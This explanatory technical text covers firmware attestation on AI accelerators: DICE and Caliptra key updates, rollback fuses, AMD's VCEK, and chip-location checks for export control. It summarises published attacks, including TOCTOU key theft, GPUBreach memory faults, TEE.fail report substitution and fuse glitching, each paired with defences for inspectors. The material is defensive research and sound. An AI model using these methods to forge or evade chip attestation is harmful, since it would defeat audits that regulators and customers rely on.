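Once someone has approved a release, the owner has to install it without making the chip unrecognizable to verifiers. This is harder with DICE because the chip's keys depend on its firmware, so a legitimate update has the same effects as tampering. The chip gets new keys, its old certificates don't match them, and it can't decrypt data that it sealed under the old keys. To deal with this, designers keep one key that doesn't depend on the updated firmware and use it to certify the new keys. They also need a way to reject old releases, or an owner could reinstall one with a known flaw.

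### An update from start to finish

In Caliptra, the stable key is the LDevID key, which depends on the chip's permanent secrets and not on any firmware. An update that includes a full restart goes like this:

1. The maker signs the new release, and the verifier adds its hashes to the reference values.
2. The owner re-encrypts any data that only the old firmware's keys can unlock.
3. The chip restarts. Caliptra's ROM checks the release's signatures and version number, and the chip derives and certifies its new keys layer by layer, starting from the LDevID key. The ROM erases the LDevID private key before any replaceable firmware starts.
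4. The verifier requests a report, follows the certificates back to the same LDevID as before, and compares the new measurements with the reference values.

The maker's certificate authority doesn't have to sign anything for an individual chip when its firmware is updated. In the toy example from the earlier sections, updating layer 1 changes its secret from 753 to 459, but layer 0 still gets the same secret, 590, and can certify layer 1's new key. If layer 0 changes too, the key derived from the UDS (123) certifies layer 0's new key.

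Caliptra can also update its runtime firmware without a restart, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't allow the first mutable code or the owner's signing keys to change this way. A fix to the first mutable code therefore has to wait until the owner can restart the chip.

Step 2 takes some planning because some of Caliptra's keys depend on the sequence of firmware versions a chip has loaded since its last restart. Suppose a chip starts with release A and updates to B and then C without restarting. Its key reflects the sequence A, B, C. After the next restart, the chip loads C directly and gets a different key, even though the firmware is the same. If a TPM releases a secret only to the holder of the earlier key, the chip loses access to that secret.

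The DICE Protection Environment's simulation feature lets the chip reseal the secret to its future key before the restart. This doesn't work for a new release of Caliptra's own firmware, because the old firmware doesn't have the new firmware's secret. The owner must first install the new release without a restart, then let it run the simulation.

### When the first firmware holds the identity

In some DICE designs, the permanent code only computes a secret, and the first firmware derives the chip's long-term identity key from that secret. Updating that firmware therefore replaces the key and the identity. Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Lazarus Effect* that the server managing such devices can't match the new identity to the old one, or even confirm that a device installed the update.

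They propose an extension called DICE++. During setup, each device creates a random identifier $u$ and a secret $K$ and shares both with the server. Neither changes when the firmware does. At each boot, DICE++ measures the firmware and gives it the key

$$A = \mathrm{KDF}(K,\ H(\text{firmware} \parallel u))$$

The firmware uses $A$ to compute an HMAC over its new public key and $u$. The server knows $K$, $u$ and the contents of the update, so it can compute the same HMAC. If the two match, the new key belongs to the old device, and that device is running the update.

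This suits a company that manages its own sensors. If the owner ran the server, it wouldn't convince an inspector, because anyone who knows $K$ can compute a valid answer for a device that never installed the update. DICE++ also doesn't make all early code replaceable. In the prototype by Huber and colleagues, $K$ depends on a measurement of DICE++ itself (1,668 lines of C), so changing that code would break the link to the old identity.

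### Old releases with valid signatures

Rollback means reinstalling an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Suppose release 4 has a bug that lets an attacker falsify measurements, and release 5 fixes it. The signature on release 4 stays valid, so secure boot alone will still start it. The vendor could revoke the signing key, but that would block every release signed with it, and Caliptra has room for only four of the vendor's elliptic-curve keys.

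Makers therefore put the security version number, which goes up with each security fix, inside the signed release, so the owner can't change it without invalidating the signature. In this example, each release's security version number is the same as its release number.

| Measure | Does it stop release 4? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | No | Nothing, because the signature is valid |
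| Minimum version in one-way fuses | Yes, once the minimum is 5 | The chip's minimum, if the report includes it |
| Verifier's minimum version | No | That the chip is running release 4 now |
| Version-dependent keys | No | That the chip can't sign as release 5 |
| Journey register | No | That release 4 has run since the last full restart |

A customer can still refuse to send data to a GPU whose firmware is below the verifier's minimum version, but the GPU will keep running release 4.

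### How the fuses enforce a minimum

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* represents the minimum allowed SVN as a row of ones in fuses. With eight fuse bits, a minimum of 3 is 00000111 and a minimum of 5 is 00011111. Raising the minimum only requires burning more bits, and nobody can lower it because a burned bit cannot return to 0. The chip refuses any firmware release numbered below the minimum.

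Only ROM code burns these fuses, and only before replaceable firmware takes control and when an authenticated release specifies a higher minimum version. Malware in the runtime firmware therefore can't raise the minimum to lock the owner out. If power fails during this process, the chip finishes burning the fuses at the next boot.

A higher minimum makes it harder to recover from a bad update. For some components of the host chip, a release can therefore have a minimum below its own number. A release numbered 10 with a minimum of 7 still lets the owner go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. For Caliptra's own firmware, the minimum rises to the release's own number.

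A minimum that is set too high can't be lowered. If the maker sets a component's minimum to 7 when it meant 5, the chip will never accept versions 5 and 6, and any replacement must be numbered 7 or higher. The fuses can also run out. Once a component with eight bits has used them all, its minimum stays at 8, and the chip continues to enforce it. The minimum also stays in place when the chip is sold.

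Caliptra also has a fuse that disables the version check. CHIPS Alliance intends it for development and manufacturing, but it may be possible to burn it in the field on some chips, so an inspector should check whether it has been burned. The certificate for Caliptra's first mutable code lists the firmware's version number and the minimum in the fuses, and one of its hashes covers the disable fuse. The inspector can require both numbers to be at least 5 and reject chips with the check disabled.

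An owner who never installs release 5 can avoid the higher minimum in the fuses, because the chip never receives the command to burn them. The verifier can reject this owner's firmware using its own minimum, but only when the chip produces a report. Without the fuses, a different owner could install release 5 for an inspection and run release 4 the rest of the time, so an inspector needs both the fuses and the verifier's minimum.

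Security version numbers may not track the changes an inspector cares about. A release that adds a usage limit but fixes no flaw could keep the previous release's number, so the fuses would accept either. To block the older release, the inspector would have to persuade the maker to raise the number. Rollback protection can also work against the inspector. If a later release fixes a flaw and removes the limit, as release C did in the previous section, its higher minimum can stop the chip from going back to the release that had the limit.

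### Keys that depend on the version

Fuses control which firmware can start. A chip can also use the version number to control which secrets each release receives. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the secret for each version is the hash of the secret for the next version. In this example, 5 is the highest version and $S$ is its secret. The last column sets $S$ to 500 and uses the toy function from the earlier sections with the second input fixed at 1, so $H(a) = (31a + 17) \bmod 997$.

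| Firmware version | Secret it receives | Secrets it can compute | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $S$ | Versions 5, 4, 3 and older | 500 |
| 4 | $H(S)$ | Versions 4, 3 and older | 562 |
| 3 | $H(H(S))$ | Version 3 and older | 490 |

This gives the same protection as the versioned sealing described earlier. Version 5 can hash $S$ once to read data that version 4 encrypted. If the owner reinstalls version 4, that firmware receives only $H(S)$ and can't compute $S$ from it, so it can't read data that version 5 encrypted.

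The chain also limits the damage from a leak. If a bug in version 3 exposes its secret, $H(H(S))$, an attacker can compute the secrets for older versions but not for 4 or 5. However, the code that gives out the secrets has to handle $S$ itself, so a leak there would expose every version's secret.

Caliptra calls its chain a key ladder. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM starts with a secret derived from the LDevID's secret and applies a one-way function once for each step from the highest possible version down to the current one. If the highest version were 128, the ROM would apply the function 123 times for version 5. The starting secret also depends on the chip's lifecycle stage and on whether debugging is locked, so unlocking debugging doesn't give an owner the normal secrets.

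The ladder has an extra rule for updates without a restart. If a chip starts with version 5 and then switches to version 4, assuming the fuses still allow it, the ROM replaces $S$ with $H(S)$. If the chip then returns to version 5, that version can't receive $S$ again until the chip fully restarts.

The ladder also depends on the signature check. Someone with the maker's signing key could give malicious firmware the highest possible number. The ROM would then release the secret at the top of the ladder to that firmware, which could compute all the other secrets from it.

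### AMD's versioned signing key

AMD's EPYC server CPUs have a confidential computing feature, SEV-SNP, that protects virtual machines from the company hosting them. SEV-SNP signs attestation reports with a version-dependent key. AMD's GPUs may work differently.

*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the CPU makes by combining a secret unique to the chip with the version numbers of four components: the security processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode. According to documentation from enclaive, a software vendor, a chip can compute the VCEK for its current versions or older ones, but not for newer ones. Enclaive also notes that earlier generations of SEV relied on the security processor to report its own version number, which flawed firmware might have falsified.

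After an update, AMD's server, not the CPU, certifies the CPU's new key. The host or the verifier sends the server the chip's identifier and the version numbers, and the server generates a certificate valid for seven years. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lets customers request certificates for versions that AMD hasn't released yet, so they can update without waiting for the server. It isn't clear how far ahead they can request them, because the specification also lists an error for numbers above a component's latest version.

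This convenience suggests that AMD can compute each chip's keys. On AMD's older SEV-SNP processors, three of the version numbers have 128 possible values and the fourth has 256. That makes about 537 million combinations per chip, too many for the factory to have recorded a public key for each. AMD's server presumably derives the keys from a stored secret. If so, AMD, or a government with power over it, could sign false reports for any chip and version. With Caliptra, the chip derives and certifies its own new keys, so the maker doesn't need a copy of the chip's secret.

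| | Caliptra's signing keys | Caliptra's key ladder | AMD's VCEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firmware input | Hashes | One version number | Several version numbers |
| Use | Signing certificates and reports | Secrets that must survive updates | Signing reports |
| Who certifies a new key | The chip, starting from the LDevID | No certificate needed | AMD's server |
| Different for two releases with the same version number? | Yes | No | No |

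The last row matters to an inspector who wants to tell two releases apart. Any change to the measured firmware changes Caliptra's signing keys, but a VCEK changes only when a version number does.

AMD also separates installing an update from making it permanent. The CPU tracks the current version, which is running, and the committed version, which is the oldest it will accept. A host can load version 3 while the committed version is still 1, test the new version, and then commit it. A third value, the reported version, determines which VCEK signs the report. The host can keep this value at an older version until customers have the new certificates. The reported version can't exceed the committed version, which can't exceed the current one.

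To rule out rollback, a verifier should check the committed version, because the owner can still replace the current version with any older release down to the committed one. But the firmware fills in that field, so flawed firmware could misreport it. AMD also puts version numbers in the certificate, and flawed old firmware can't obtain a newer version's key. The verifier should check that the certificate's version numbers correspond to firmware with the fix before trusting the other fields.

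### Proving that a patched chip has recovered

A patched chip can prove that it is running the fix if the flaw exposed no secret from below the patched layer. Suppose a bug in release 4's runtime firmware leaked the firmware's CDI. An attacker can't use that CDI to derive the key for release 5, so the verifier only has to stop accepting release 4.

A flaw in the first mutable code is more serious, because this code certifies the runtime firmware. An attacker who steals this code's secret can create a key on a laptop and issue it a certificate that lists release 5's approved runtime measurement. The forged chain must still include the old first mutable code's certificate, which the ROM signed. The verifier must therefore reject every chain that contains the old code, even if the listed runtime measurement is current. The patched chip can recover because the ROM derives the new code's secret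 from the LDevID's secret, which the old code never had.

Patching firmware doesn't make its earlier reports trustworthy. If a bug in release 4 let an attacker falsify measurements, an inspector should discount the reports that release 4 signed while someone might have been exploiting the bug. A customer should also replace any secrets that release 4 could read.

Another problem with updating without a restart is that flawed firmware could have tampered with data that its successor inherits. CHIPS Alliance gives an example in which release B is known to be bad, and A and C are presumed good. Two chips now run C and have identical current measurements, but one updated directly from A to C and the other ran B in between.

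The verifier asks for the journey register described earlier and a log of every release since the last full restart. It first uses the certificates to confirm that the chip is running C and has good first mutable code, so it can trust C to read the register correctly. It then replays the log and looks for B. While B was running, it could have altered the measurements of other components that Caliptra keeps in memory, but it couldn't have removed its own measurement from the register. If B appears in the log, the verifier can require a full restart and a new report.

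### Flaws in permanent boot code

None of this repairs a flaw in the code that reads the UDS. The maker can't change that code, and a fix in the next layer doesn't help because an owner can trigger the bug before that layer starts. A leaked UDS also gives the thief the keys for future releases, so a forged report looks the same as one from the patched firmware. Huber and colleagues consider a device irrecoverably compromised once its UDS has leaked.

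If the manufacturer can update the DICE, it can fix a bug in it, but it can't restore the secrecy of a leaked UDS. The update also leaves the chips' keys unchanged, so a verifier can't use them to tell which chips have the fix.

The maker can revoke a chip's identity if it knows the chip's secret has leaked. But every chip with the same ROM has the same bug, and nobody can tell from the reports which owners have exploited it. An inspector would have to either reject all chips of that model until the owners replaced them, or accept their reports as weaker evidence and rely more on other checks.

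## What a valid attestation report does not prove

A valid attestation report proves that someone with access to a certified key signed a fresh nonce and a list of hashes. An inspector usually wants to know more, such as whether the GPU that does a company's work is running approved firmware today. To conclude that from the report, they must assume that nothing changed after the chip took its measurements, that the measurements cover every component that matters, that the report came from the GPU doing the work, and that nobody has extracted the chip's secrets. For each assumption, researchers have found hardware on which it fails.

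### Firmware that changes after the measurement

DICE and measured boot both hash firmware before it starts. If an attacker later alters the firmware in memory, the registers and keys stay the same, and a new report still lists the approved hashes. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

A restart may not expose a lasting change to the firmware, even though the chip measures its stored firmware again. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) demonstrates this with malware that entered a running device and saved the attestation key that the device had derived from its genuine firmware. After later restarts, the device had altered firmware but kept signing with the saved key, so the server's check still passed.

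The attack needs an exploitable memory bug in the last firmware layer, which holds the attestation key, and an attacker who knows the firmware. Hristozov and colleagues planted the bug themselves on a low-cost microcontroller, a class of chip with few defenses against such bugs. They cite a survey in which only three of 20 operating systems for these chips could stop data from running as code. Their result therefore doesn't show that an H100 has the same weakness, especially if the GPU keeps its signing key in a separate partition, as an NVIDIA engineer has said it does. But the risk applies to any chip that lets ordinary firmware read the key. A valid signature from such a chip shows only that it had approved firmware when it derived the key, which could have been months ago.

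The paper compares five remedies:

| Remedy | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug in an update | The new firmware gets a key that the malware never had | The bug may stay unknown for a long time |
| Secure boot, with restarts that the server can force | The chip refuses the altered firmware at the next restart | Needs extra hardware, and restarts interrupt work |
| Add a new input to the key at each boot | A key saved from an earlier boot stops working | Each new attestation needs a restart |
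| Attest first, then erase the key | Malware that arrives later finds no key to copy | Each new attestation needs a restart |
| Write the firmware in a memory-safe language such as Rust | Rules out many of the bugs that let malware in | Someone has to rewrite the existing code |

Hristozov and colleagues consider the third and fourth remedies suitable for most uses. The toy function from the earlier sections, $f(a, b) = (31a + 17b) \bmod 997$, shows how the extra input works. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce before each restart, and the chip mixes it with the UDS (123) before adding the firmware's measurement (45):

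$$f(f(123, 7), 45) = 26 \qquad f(f(123, 8), 45) = 553$$

Malware that saved the secret 26 when the nonce was 7 can't answer once the verifier has changed the nonce to 8. If the malware has also altered the stored firmware, so that its measurement is now 46, the chip derives 570 and certifies the wrong hash. The Trusted Computing Group requires the evidence to show every variable input, so the nonce would also appear in the certificate, where the verifier could check it.

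The DICE Protection Environment should also stop this attack, because firmware never receives a key that it could save.

An inspector who requests a report every hour from a GPU that hasn't restarted may get the same boot-time hashes 24 times a day. A fresh nonce in each request proves that the signature is new, but the measurements may date from the last boot. The inspector learns more from one report after a full restart, which the owner could schedule between jobs, than from these hourly reports.

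TPMs have the same gap. Hristozov and colleagues describe a 2008 demonstration in which a TPM's attestation still succeeded after code it had already measured was modified. The proposed defense would have the computer's memory hardware catch any write to measured memory and update the TPM's registers. Other researchers have proposed logging when memory changes, or having the device measure itself at unpredictable times.

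### Memory faults that give a program more privileges

An attacker may not need a bug in the firmware. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program could gain access to all the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, by causing errors in its memory chips. The program could then read another program's cryptographic keys. It could also change the code of a math library in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80% to zero. It could take control of the host computer through weaknesses in the driver.

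The attacks targeted data, application code and the driver, all of which can change without affecting boot-time measurements of the GPU's firmware. A verifier that checked only those measurements would have had no reason to reject the GPU.

The attack worked with memory error correction turned off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such GPUs with error correction off by default, since it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. The A6000 also has a different type of memory from the H100 and B200, and Lin and colleagues knew of no similar attack on the type those server GPUs use. NVIDIA says in a security notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected by this kind of memory error. Whether the attack works in confidential computing mode is unknown.

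Turning on error correction blocks the published attack, though other researchers have defeated error correction in CPU memory by causing more errors at once than it could detect. Lin and colleagues also recommend changes that only NVIDIA or the memory makers can make. The driver could store the tables that control memory access far from users' data and treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted. Memory chips could count accesses and intervene before errors occur.

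An inspector could make error correction a condition of passing, provided that NVIDIA confirms that one of the measurement records covers it.

### Components that nobody measured

An accurate report can also leave out the component that matters. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, have a microcontroller that schedules work and has access to protected memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the operating system loads this microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file and that nothing checks its signature. Other researchers had exploited this in an attack called MOLE, in which an attacker who already controlled the operating system could replace the firmware, read protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second, and change an AI model's results while everything appeared normal.

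Several research designs for protected computing on these GPUs control access to memory but trust the microcontroller. A verifier could therefore receive correct measurements of every protected program while unmeasured firmware reads those programs' data.

In Hasan's defense, FAARM, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, called the secure monitor, verifies the maker's signature on the firmware, rejects older versions, and locks the firmware's memory before the microcontroller starts. Without the lock, the operating system could swap the firmware between the check and the start. Hasan tested FAARM only in software emulation, where it blocked altered firmware and took 1.34 milliseconds on average. FAARM assumes that the attacker can't compromise the secure monitor or physically reach the device.

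NVIDIA's data-center GPUs check signatures on their firmware, so the Mali attack doesn't directly apply to them. But their attestation also has gaps in coverage. For example, a developer modified the kernel driver without causing attestation to fail.

A customer can extend attestation to the driver by having the CPU attest the virtual machine, but that evidence may also have gaps. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, discusses configuration tables that the host passes to a virtual machine at startup. These tables can contain code that runs with access to the machine's private memory. Intel's technology can measure them, but the post reports that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for a verifier to compare the resulting hash with.

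The best protection against this kind of failure is an inventory of every processor on the GPU card that runs replaceable code, showing which measurement record covers each one. An inspector should ask the maker for this inventory before relying on the GPU's reports. If a processor has no record, the maker must add one or the inspector must treat its firmware as unknown.

### A genuine report from another computer

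In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a workload with no hardware protection could pass NVIDIA's attestation. They first extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose software was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report claiming that any computer was running a protected virtual machine. They then obtained an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own.

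The attackers needed physical access to the Intel server and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. They didn't extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or change any GPU firmware. The GPU's report was genuine, and the GPU could sign whatever nonce the verifier chose, so the checks described earlier wouldn't have caught the substitution. The verifier had a CPU report and a GPU report, but no proof that both chips were in the same machine. NVIDIA's GPUs didn't bind their reports to a specific virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

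An owner could use the same weakness against an inspector. Suppose a company declares GPU X, installs the approved release B on it and leaves it idle, while running its work on GPU Y with other firmware. When the inspector sends a nonce to the server doing the work, the server forwards it to X and returns X's answer. Looking up the device identifier doesn't reveal the substitution, because X is on the list of declared GPUs. The report proves that X runs release B, but not that X does the work.

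### Binding the GPU to the virtual machine

One way to connect the two reports is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. An Intel or AMD CPU report has space for data supplied by the virtual machine, and the CPU's signature covers that data. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's attestation report there, along with details of the machine. A different GPU report substituted later would not match the signed CPU report.

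By contrast, Intel's combined check collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently, so it doesn't by itself show that the two chips are connected.

Nesting the reports also has limits. The CPU's signature shows that the virtual machine supplied a certain GPU report, but not where the virtual machine got it. The verifier has to check that the virtual machine's measured software accepts reports only from a GPU attached to it. Nesting also wouldn't have stopped Chuang and colleagues, who could sign a CPU report with any contents.

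A stronger connection would come from the hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for assigning a device on PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its expansion cards, to one protected virtual machine. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the isolated area in which confidential computing runs.) *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how it works with two other standards:

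1. When the host assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, a trusted component on the CPU side contacts the GPU's own security manager. It uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and measurements.
2. The trusted component passes this evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. A standard called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the traffic on the PCIe link.
4. Once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU, the GPU can read and write the machine's private memory directly. The CPU's memory hardware keeps out devices that the virtual machine hasn't accepted.

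With TDISP, the CPU enforces the GPU assignment, so the virtual machine no longer has to trust the host about which GPU it is using.

By mid-2026 this protection was not yet available on NVIDIA's B200 servers. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell covers direct access with TDISP, but the generally available single-GPU mode on the B200 still relies on a bounce buffer. Software encrypts data before placing it in this buffer, which is shared memory outside the virtual machine's protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, dated June 2026, reports that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping for its B200 system. Linux gained initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned for later releases.

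Speed is another reason for customers to want TDISP. In the June benchmark, data moved between the CPU and a B200 through the bounce buffer at only about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU.

NVIDIA announced confidential computing for whole Vera Rubin racks in January 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Treating a rack as one protected system could make it harder to substitute a report from elsewhere, but the announcement alone doesn't establish that each GPU's report is bound to a virtual machine. A buyer can test this by requesting a report from one server and trying to present it as another server's.

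Even with TDISP, the verifier relies on the CPU's report of which GPU is attached. Someone with a stolen CPU key could forge that report too.

### Secrets and fuses in the owner's hands

Someone who holds a chip may be able to forge its attestation reports or burn its fuses. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin reported that a person with physical access to an AMD server CPU could extract secrets from its secure processor and use them to forge attestation reports. In November 2026, Kate reported in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that someone holding a card with NVIDIA's older GA100 chip could burn fuses of their choice. Kate turned a restricted mining card into roughly the equivalent of an A100.

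Neither finding shows that a current AI accelerator has the same weakness. The AMD research covered CPUs that are now several generations old. The GA100 finding concerns fuse settings, and the chip predates the H100's confidential computing features. Kate doesn't report extracting an identity key or forging a report.

The findings don't show that current chips are safe, either. NVIDIA lists countermeasures against fault injection among the features it had added by the Ampere generation, which includes the GA100. Such a list therefore doesn't prove that a chip resists an owner with time and equipment. Designers can limit the damage by ensuring that burning an extra fuse can only add restrictions, as with Caliptra's minimum version numbers.

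### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all limit their security promises when the attacker has physical access. In its 2025 security notice *TEE.fail*, Intel said that the research doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. According to the Ethereum forum post, AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates.

Intel couldn't completely fix existing CPUs even if it changed its position. Its server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and the attack relied on this. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change this because the encryption is built into the hardware. An earlier Intel design for PCs resisted this kind of attack but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version gave up that resistance to protect up to a terabyte.

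The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a large cloud provider. The provider has guards, cameras and access controls, and would lose a lot of business if it were caught attacking its customers' machines. But Goodin points out that entire industries now rely on these protections, including finance and defense contracting. Some of these industries have no trusted provider guarding the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their computer was.

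An inspector faces the same problem, because the guards at the data center work for the owner. And Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, notes that a CPU's report certifies the chip's model and what it launched, but provides no evidence of where the chip is.

### Vouching for a chip's location

Attestation can't rule out physical attacks, but an organization can vouch that a chip is in a place where they would be difficult. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization read each CPU's unique identifier from evidence signed by the CPU maker, then issue its own certificate for that identifier. The verifier attests the CPU as usual, then checks that the identifier matches a certificate from an organization it trusts. In tests, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

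The scheme certifies the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with security updates. The scheme should detect a key stolen from a machine outside the organization, since the CPU maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If the organization sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can revoke the identifier's certificate without waiting for the CPU maker.

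Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with three similar schemes:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Which CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organizations, which vote on additions to a shared registry | Those in the registry |
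| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD and Arm |

These would help an inspector only if the inspector, or a third party that the company under inspection doesn't control, issued the certificates. TEE Anchor also covers only CPUs. An inspector could extend the idea to GPUs by certifying the unique identifier in NVIDIA's attestation results, but would first have to confirm that the GPU with that identifier was in the building.

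Detecting a report borrowed from another GPU requires site inspection. An inspector can connect directly to a GPU, request a report and watch for messages going elsewhere. This detects borrowing only during the visit, and it can't show whether someone copied the GPU's secret beforehand.

An inspector could put a **tamper-evident seal** on a server so that nobody can open the server between visits without leaving a mark. Proof of Cloud uses a similar idea, with radio tags that reveal tampering as well as witnesses who see the machine in person. A broken seal doesn't prove that the owner extracted a secret, but it shows which chips the inspector should stop trusting until someone has examined them.

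Repeated attestation can reveal that a GPU has been missing, because a sealed server can't answer requests while its owner has it offline to work on it. The requests would have to be frequent, since the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes according to the forum post, and a daily check leaves a gap 96 times as long. Servers also go offline for ordinary maintenance, so a missed request is only a reason to inspect the seal. Repeating the check no longer helps once someone has copied a chip's secret.

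### Signs and remedies

In several of the cases below, the attestation report itself looks normal, and any sign has to come from somewhere else.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware changes after the chip measures it | None until a restart, and perhaps none then if malware has saved the key | Restart with a new input to the key, and keep the key away from ordinary firmware |
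| Memory faults give a program more privileges | None in the boot measurements | Turn on error correction, and isolate the tables that control memory access |
| Nobody measures a component | No record for it in the report or the manifest | Check its signature, lock its memory and add a measurement |
| The report comes from another GPU | None in the report, but a direct check on site can reveal it | Bind the GPU to the virtual machine, with TDISP where available |
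| Someone steals a CPU's attestation key | A chip identifier that no trusted organization has certified, if the CPU came from elsewhere | Require an independent endorsement such as TEE Anchor, and revoke the key |
| Someone extracts a GPU's secret | Possibly a broken seal, a missed request or the same identity in two places | Seal the server, inspect the site and revoke the GPU's identity |
| Someone changes a fuse setting | Features or memory that the card's model shouldn't have | Compare the card with its specification, and design fuses that can only add restrictions |

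## Using firmware attestation to enforce rules on AI chips

A regulator can attach rules to a chip's attestation reports, and NVIDIA already collects such reports partly for export control. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the U.S. export control agency.

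The service was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in 2025. The company is now also applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that these rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

### What Fleet Intelligence checks

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent gets signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail. NVIDIA runs this check daily or on demand. The agent also reports temperature, power use, errors and how busy each GPU is. Unlike the signed measurements, these readings come from software on the host, so an operator with administrator rights could falsify them.

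Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but doesn't attest them, even though an H100 can produce an attestation report. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent's manual, also lists the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations as passing the installation check. The service therefore probably attests the firmware of far fewer GPUs than it covers.

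### What attestation adds to a location claim

An auditor who is told that a particular GPU is in Singapore needs evidence that this GPU answered and that the answer came from Singapore. Attestation provides the first piece of evidence.

The second part needs other evidence. Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", which can be data centers or countries, but the zone is a label the operator types in when enrolling a machine. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, a machine without a label appears as "Unassigned". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess whether GPUs are at authorized sites.

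The delay before an answer arrives limits how far away the responder can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the responder is at most 1,500 km away. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

If the agent answers the timed message, however, the delay locates the agent's server, which could be passing attestation requests to a GPU somewhere else. To locate the GPU, the verifier has to time an answer that the GPU itself signs, and signing takes time. The hardware TPM mentioned earlier needed 209 milliseconds for a quote, long enough for light to travel to the far side of the Earth and back. A verifier would have to know the GPU's signing time and subtract it, and each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 km to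 the possible distance.

### What happens when a GPU stops reporting

The agent is an ordinary service on the host, and the operator can stop it with one command. The operator can also unenroll the machine, which deletes the agent's credentials and ends its reports to NVIDIA. Neither step affects the GPU, which keeps computing. The agent is read-only, so NVIDIA can't use it to switch the GPU off.

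Any penalty therefore has to come from outside the chip. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't set one for missing reports, though the company says it will keep checking at customers' sites that its products are where they are allowed to be. NVIDIA can also withhold business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

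A GPU may stop reporting for a legitimate reason, since operators also unenroll machines they are retiring. But if 1,000 GPUs disappear from one company's inventory in the same week, NVIDIA has a good reason to visit. A GPU that smugglers diverted before anyone enrolled it never appears in the inventory, so finding it requires comparing the inventory with sales records.

### The Chip Security Act

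The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. As of December 4, 2026, it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed.

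The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The department would have one year after enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable with techniques feasible on the day of enactment.

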